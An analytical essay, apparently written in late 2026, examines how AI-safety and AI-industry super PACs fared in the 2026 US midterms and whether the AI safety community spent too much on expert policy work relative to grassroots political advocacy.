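| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25m each); Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna ($25m) | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Lost its competitive races in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40m, to a linked non-profit); Dario Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Binding rules for frontier developers, with support from both parties | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
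| Tomorrow Together | Democratic donors | To make Republicans' record on AI an election issue | All six of its targets lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Employees of AI companies; two unions of teachers and professors | To make the industry's money politically toxic | All five of its targets lost |

The industry's side was outspent, which few people would have predicted. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, and Hashim recalls expecting it to dominate the midterms. But it reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Brockman withdrew a further $25 million after OpenAI staff objected, and the investor Ron Conway, another donor, made it known that he regretted donating at all. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent.

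Its biggest fight was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to stop Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

The two largest networks, Public First and Leading the Future, spent more than $50 million in nearly 50 races on advertisements that largely avoided AI (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). Both presumably had research on what moves votes. Evidently, Leading the Future didn't think it could win by attacking AI regulation, and Public First didn't think it could win by warning of catastrophe. A candidate who wins because of such advertisements may be grateful to the network that paid for them,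 but she has no reason to think her voters elected her to regulate frontier AI.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together did attack candidates over AI, so their results are a better test of whether the issue wins votes. They spent much less than the two largest networks.

### How much of the result was about AI

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and took more than 40 House seats from Republicans. President Trump's unpopularity helped them a lot. In July, 42% of registered voters already thought of their vote for Congress as a vote against Trump, and 22% as a vote for him, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026).

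Public First's network supported candidates from both parties. Gage lists four Democrats it backed, all of whom won, and five Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. If support for AI safety had been decisive, more of the Republicans should have won.

Democrats won two races in which the industry group Leading the Future backed candidates from different parties. In Florida's 25th district, it backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. In South Carolina, it backed the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost to the Democrat, Annie Andrews.

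Super PACs' results also look more impressive than they are because many of the candidates they back were already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026) shows in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general-election money into safe seats.

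Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together chose harder races, and Gage credits them with a record of 11 for 11. Both groups targeted Jon Husted in the Ohio Senate race, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a terrible year for Republicans. If each of the nine had an 85% chance of losing without either group's involvement, and their results were independent, all nine would lose about 23% of the time. The real chance would be higher, because a national wave moves many races in the same direction.

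The defeat of the tenth target, Jimmy Gomez of California, is more interesting because he is a Democrat, so a Democratic wave can't explain it. But his defeat could have had many other causes.

Husted's race also shows that heavy spending doesn't guarantee a win. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep the Democrat, Sherrod Brown, out of the Senate, but he won. CBS News (2026) found that Ohioans who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Brown, but so did those who thought the economy was doing badly. Many voters must have belonged to both groups.

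Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored every member of Congress on AI policy. Of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the morning after the election, 13 counted as AI "boosters". Boosters may have been just as common among Republicans who survived in similar seats, but Newsweek doesn't make that comparison. On its scorecard, the parties' average positions were far apart only on data centres and close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, so voters could not have got stricter safety rules just by choosing one party over the other.

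However, Democrats who emphasised data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. *Reason* suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, which left Democrats with less to attack. Democrats in difficult districts may also have been more likely to campaign on the issue. Either could explain the result, so the figures don't prove that the message failed.

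An exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground areas. Climate Power, the climate group that released the poll, has an interest in the result (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center*, 2026). In September, a New York Times/Siena poll had given Republicans a small lead on handling AI in general (Rothschild, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, 2026). Voters may have changed their minds in between, or some may trust one party on data centres and the other on AI.

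The local ballot measures are much clearer evidence, because people could vote on data centres without choosing a party. The industry lost 40 of the 41 by most counts, though Reason counts two industry wins. In Edgewater, Florida, residents wrote a ban into the city's charter, and Perry, Ohio, imposed financial and operating conditions on large developers that want tax breaks, according to a Semafor report quoted by Merchant (2026) in *A generative election*. Public concern can evidently become law quickly when the harm is nearby and voters can decide the matter directly, but no ballot measure addressed the training of frontier models.

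PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won elections for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, where developers have been building many of them. These governors can restrict construction, tax breaks and electricity deals. They may also sign state laws on frontier AI, but they didn't commit to that in their campaigns.

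### Leicht's forecasts

In February 2025 Leicht thought the AI safety community couldn't rely on voters, the Democratic Party or state laws. The midterms and the new laws are relevant to all three judgments.

He was mostly right about voters. Few of them rank AI safety among their main concerns, and those who voted on AI were mostly thinking of data centres. He also expected opponents of regulation to tie their case to growth, bureaucracy and competition with China. Those arguments have worked less well than he feared, since the industry's own super PACs mostly talked about other issues.

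His description of the Democrats has held up less well, although it was still fairly accurate in autumn 2026. Pew Research Center found in July that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In September, Winsor (2026) complained in *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* that Democrats had done little to turn public anger about AI into a platform, with data centres a partial exception.

Individual Democrats were moving faster than their party. Candidates in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races aired advertisements against technology companies or data centres. In Michigan, Abdul El-Sayed called for a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence. He beat a Republican whom a pro-industry group had spent about $1 million to help. Wiener won a House seat in San Francisco, and Manny Rutinel won one in Colorado, where he had sponsored an early state law on AI. Leicht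 had concluded from Bores's defeat in June that candidates elsewhere had learned to avoid the subject, but by November many were campaigning on at least its most popular part.

Democrats won their majority before agreeing on what to do about frontier AI, so the next two years will be the first proper test of Leicht's view that a party in power legislates for the causes it has adopted.

He was most clearly wrong about state laws. He doubted that a Texas law would affect how superintelligence arrives, and the AI law Texas passed in 2025 does mostly cover deliberate misuse and government use of AI. But California, where many of the leading developers have their headquarters, now regulates them directly, as do New York and Illinois. He also feared that voters and politicians would blame the whole safety movement for an unpopular detail of some state law. No such detail was prominent in the midterms,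 although the industry had ample money to publicise one.

His low expectations of state laws are still partly justified. No state has yet given an official the power to stop the release of a model, and laws in Texas and elsewhere are too weak to shape the singularity.

### What the new Congress would have to pass

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Any bill it passes will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. Because of this and the Senate filibuster, the Democrats will need Republican help to pass almost anything that limits AI companies.

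They will also have other demands to meet. Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) reports that voters in both parties wanted Congress to focus on prices and the war with Iran. A bill that made data centres pay for their own electricity would address the concern about prices and reward many of the people who voted against the industry, but it wouldn't change how companies train or test their models.

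Electoral success would count as safety policy only if Congress passed a law that changed what a company does when it has a dangerous model. At a minimum, the law would have to cover models that a company uses only internally. Someone outside the company would need the right to test those models and inspect the company's records. A public body would need the power to delay a release or halt a training run, and penalties would have to be large enough that a company couldn't treat them as a cost of doing business.

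None of the state laws does all of this. A federal law that copied California's would add little, and if it also overrode state laws, it could leave developers with fewer duties than they will have in Illinois from 2028. The Sanders–Casar bill easily meets the standard, but Trump is very unlikely to sign it.

Casar's narrower ban on AI that builds better AI might attract more support. The banned activity would be hard to define, because companies already use AI for much of their research. Anthropic's own policy uses a doubling in the speed of AI progress as one sign that a model has crossed the threshold, but only the companies have the information needed to measure that. A ban would do little unless the law also gave inspectors access to that information.

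Public concern might become law through the Republican Party. Two days after the election, Trump's first White House press secretary, Sean Spicer (2026), urged the party in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* to write Trump's accord with the AI developers into law before 2028. He thinks Republicans lost ground with voters on AI safety and can win it back. Trump could sign such a bill without admitting a mistake, and Democrats would find it hard to oppose rules for companies they had just campaigned against.

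Most of the accord's value for safety would depend on how it was drafted. If Congress only required companies to report hacks and jailbreaks, it would extend nationwide a duty similar to those in California and New York. If it let the federal testing centre, CAISI, examine a model before release and block it if the safeguards were inadequate, it would give American officials a power that Britain's institute has never had. Industry lobbyists would concentrate on that clause, and most of the voters who turned against data centres in November would probably never hear about it.

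## Was too much invested in the bet?

A law that lets officials block a dangerous model needs people who can draft it and people who can make legislators afraid to weaken it. Critics say the AI safety community funded plenty of drafting and very little pressure. Nobody has published complete figures on how the money was divided. Funders categorize their grants differently and keep some of them private, and the same money can be counted twice when one fund gives through another. The available figures can still rule out some answers.

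### Where the money and people went

The funding estimates in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of the field's main donors, add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total and more than half of the 2026 total, although the $1 billion it has allocated for 2026 also covers other catastrophic risks.

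Most of this money did not go to politics of any kind. Coefficient says that in 2025 it committed $351 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people). Its public database lists $409 million of relevant grants for that year but is incomplete, so outsiders can't calculate exactly how much was left for policy, but it was probably a small share.

If the community invested too much in experts, it was mainly in experts who study models. Some of their research helped the advisers. Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* counts only the funder's recorded technical grants for 2024 and puts them at $28 million. Of that, 68% went to evaluations and benchmarks, which a government institute needs to test models. But few people seem to have talked to officials. According to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, only one of 1,534 written submissions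 to the UN's Global Dialogue mentions "takeover", and in 2023 the industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did.

The cooperation strategy also cost little until recently. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, lists $300,000 in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Western and Chinese scientists had agreed on red lines. Larger sums came from the Astralis Foundation, which supports international cooperation in Asia, including China, and AI governance in Europe. It deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months, and by August 2026 it had mobilised more than $60 million that year. Much of this money therefore arrived after the Paris summit dropped "safety" from its name.

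Grassroots groups had far less money. PauseAI has built a presence in more than 15 countries on $600,000 since 2023, according to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. *Thoughts on my relationship to EA* puts the annual budget of its American branch at $440,000. The two figures are consistent only if the branch raises its own money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced that one technical research group had secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025.

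Some donors were more willing to pay for pressure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists speed limits, veto committees and off-switches for AI among Jaan Tallinn's priorities. But SFF is small compared with Coefficient. SFF gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that about $29 million of the 2025 money went to AI, but does not separate research from advocacy.

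Election money came late and grew quickly. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on the 2026 campaigns. That was still less than 3% of what the donors on Manifund's list expected to give that year.

Staffing was less lopsided than funding. *An Activist View of AI Governance* estimates that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate. The 2025 count behind this estimate found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates. It left out technical researchers, who would have made the imbalance much larger. The person who did the count ran the Center for AI Policy, a lobbying group that most of the big funders had turned down. He kept the list of names private, so readers can't easily check the count.

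This ratio also overstates the outside game. Many of the advocates spent their time meeting congressional staff, so the share who organised voters must have been well below 22%. A former employee of the same centre thought that between 1% and 15% of AI safety funding went to direct advocacy. Someone else who knew how the field was funded gave the employee a best guess of 2.5%, which would be around $20 million a year.

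### The groups that say they are short of money

Gates (2026) published the fullest survey of grassroots groups, *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, on 25 November 2026. It described the groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of the field, and grassroots advocacy as arguably the field's most underfunded area. Gates wanted donors to act within weeks because the chance to slow AI down will probably be brief, and worried that groups that are used to scarcity stop trying ambitious things, even when they could succeed.

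Most of the groups wrote their own entries, and nobody independently verified their claims. Gates also had a stake, having founded the cross-partisan group Humans in Control. *Announcing Humans in Control* says that political will is the main thing missing and that large numbers of organised people are the way to build it. The survey is good evidence that these groups could spend more money, but not that they would achieve more with it than other recipients would.

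Small budgets alone don't prove that a lack of money holds a movement back. Majorities tell pollsters they are worried about AI, but few people join anything. Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a proposal for message-testing experiments, calls this the "mobilization gap" and notes that there is virtually no empirical research on closing it. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points out that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a planned march on Washington, fewer than the number who work on AI safety. Organisers can fairly reply that recruiting is work that hardly any group has had the money to pay for.

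Funders had some good reasons for caution. Failed advocacy can turn a party against the cause or produce a bad law that lasts for decades, while failed research usually only wastes money. American tax law limits how much a charity may lobby and bars it from backing candidates. Some applicants were also weak. The Center for AI Policy held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, but the same former employee concedes that it hired too quickly and lost two founding members partly because they disagreed about its direction. The center ran out of money and closed in 2025.

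### What people could have known

The lack of binding federal limits on AI in December 2026 is a disappointing outcome for the community, but the decision behind it could still have been a good one. A homeowner who insures a house that never burns down has lost money without making a mistake. Whether the decision was good depends on what people could have known when they made it, and they knew very different things in 2018, 2023 and 2025.

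In 2018 Dafoe's group had about a dozen members, and the systems they feared didn't exist. Critics need to show that a public campaign could have found an audience then, more than four years before ChatGPT. A campaign could certainly have drawn on some public unease. When Baobao Zhang and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans in June 2018, 82% agreed that robots and AI needed careful management. Campaigners could also win on narrower issues, as they did in May 2019, when San Francisco barred its agencies from using facial recognition.

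But people could see a police camera, and they can agree with a pollster that a technology needs careful management without doing anything about it. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, whom Transformer quotes, argued in 2023 that AI safety advocates should copy climate activists, because the correct response to climate change in 1970 was activism rather than a foolproof plan. But Americans in 1970 were already living with smog and filthy rivers. Campaigners against superintelligence in 2018 would have had no such visible harm to point to, and would probably have attracted the sort of people who were already reading about it online. A campaign about surveillance or automated decisions might have grown much larger, but its members would have had little reason to demand limits on training.

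Concentrating on experts in 2018 was therefore reasonable. The community could still have hired a few organisers and got to know unions and civil-liberties groups, at small cost, in case the public became interested later. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces the field through 323 documented events since 2005, finds that money and research attention rarely move together and one tends to follow the other by years. If political organising has a similar lag, anyone who wanted experienced organisers in 2023 had to start paying for them well before then.

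By 2023 both the public and ministers were interested. Rishi Sunak was asking for advice, so supplying it was an excellent use of money. But people could foresee that his interest might not last and that companies with a popular product would lobby to protect it. Hoel was publicly calling for activism, and PauseAI had just started. PauseAI's entire budget since then has been less than 2% of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund alone gave in 2023. Putting most of the political effort into advice made sense that year, but leaving so little for anything else was hard to justify even then.

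In 2025 the case against the existing proportions was much stronger. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, Trump had won, and Leicht had explained in February why expert advice was losing its influence. That August Leading the Future began its campaign against regulation. It was still reasonable to be unsure about the remedy, since Leicht opposed a mass movement. But he also wanted separate groups for particular constituencies, and funders could have tried that.

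Some of the donors who did respond were reacting to their opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving after seeing what Leading the Future was doing. He didn't want a repeat of 2024, when, in his view, the crypto industry's money shaped most candidates' positions. The change has since reached 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that once interviewed Dafoe. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, the organisation's November guide for people who can't work on AI full time, Wiblin (2026) argues that the public could have even more influence than the companies if the issue became extremely important to voters.

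### An invented example

Even someone who knew all the proportions would need to know how expert work and political work affect each other. Suppose, for illustration, that the community has 100 units of effort and puts *x* into expert work and *y* into political work. The square roots below mean that each extra unit adds less than the one before.

| How the two combine | Influence | 90/10 split | Even split | 90/10 compared with even |
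|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each works alone | √x + √y | 12.6 | 14.1 | 11% worse |
| Each works alone, but expert work is three times as productive | 3√x + √y | 31.6 | 28.3 | 12% better |
| Each needs the other | √(xy) | 30 | 50 | 40% worse |
| Each harms the other | √x + √y − 0.1√(xy) | 9.6 | 9.1 | 6% better |

If each kind of work can succeed without the other, one can largely substitute for the other, and putting 90% of the effort into experts loses only about 11% of the possible influence. If expert work is also three times as productive, 90/10 is the best split. At the best split, moving one unit of effort from either side to the other gains nothing. Here that means √*x* is three times √*y*, so *x*, the effort spent on experts, is nine times *y*, the effort spent on the other work.

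The loss is much larger if the two are complements, because experts need voters to get their bills passed, and voters need experts to make sure the bills address the danger. If the two interfere with each other, splitting the units between them is a mistake. With the numbers in the last row, putting all 100 units into expert work gives 10, more than either split shown.

In the American staffing count, the split between researchers and advocates was 78/22. If researchers stood for expert work and advocates for political work, that split would lose roughly 5% if each kind of work can succeed alone and 18% if each needs the other. Many of those advocates were really lobbyists, so the true split was probably worse. The claim that the community badly over-invested in experts therefore depends on how much the two kinds of work need each other, as well as on budgets, and it needs evidence from actual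 campaigns.

### Where experts and voters needed each other

The answer seems to depend on what the community wanted. Britain got an institute with skilled staff and access to models while hardly any voters were paying attention, so expert work could evidently build an institution without public support. It has not been enough to get a government to impose binding rules on companies. At a conference that PauseAI held at the European Parliament, a member told the organisers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. Another expert briefing would have added almost nothing.

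In the data-centre votes of November 2026, residents had plenty of political force, but few would have known how to write a rule on training frontier models. The state laws on frontier AI combined political force and expertise somewhat better, because academics and advocates supplied the text and governors had some reason to fear looking careless. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* credits a similar mixture of groups with defeating the 2025 moratorium.

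Expert bodies may need political help to survive. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has funded polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions while they are politically vulnerable, on the grounds that rebuilding them later would cost far more. If this is right, some spending on politics protects what donors have already spent on expertise, and treating the two as competing halves of a budget understates the value of the political half.

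There are also cases of interference. The advertisements against Lori Trahan's draft put a coalition's commitments ahead of frontier rules that experts had wanted for years. Curi reports that some Democrats objected to Guardrails Alliance opposing members of their party because this could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI. Democrats won the House anyway, but in a closer year the experts could lose their sponsors through such a mistake.

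It is harder to tell whether political spending has damaged the experts' reputation. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (September 2026) described AI safety specialists as a "partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" and compared them to people who had worked against online disinformation. Cautious funders had feared this kind of attack. But its main targets included METR, a group that evaluates models, over its chief executive's support for open borders, and the RAND Corporation, which gets more than half its money from the federal government. Neither complaint concerns super PACs or protests, so experts who had stayed out of elections entirely would have been open to the same attack. Avoiding politics therefore protected them less than defenders of that approach had hoped.

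Donors can partly reduce the remaining risk. Coefficient announced in October 2026 that by default it would give all its shares in the AI companies it invests in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants stay independent of any profit. That addresses the suspicion that it wants to make money from regulation. It does much less to reassure a Republican official who has just watched other AI safety donors spend millions to defeat his colleagues.
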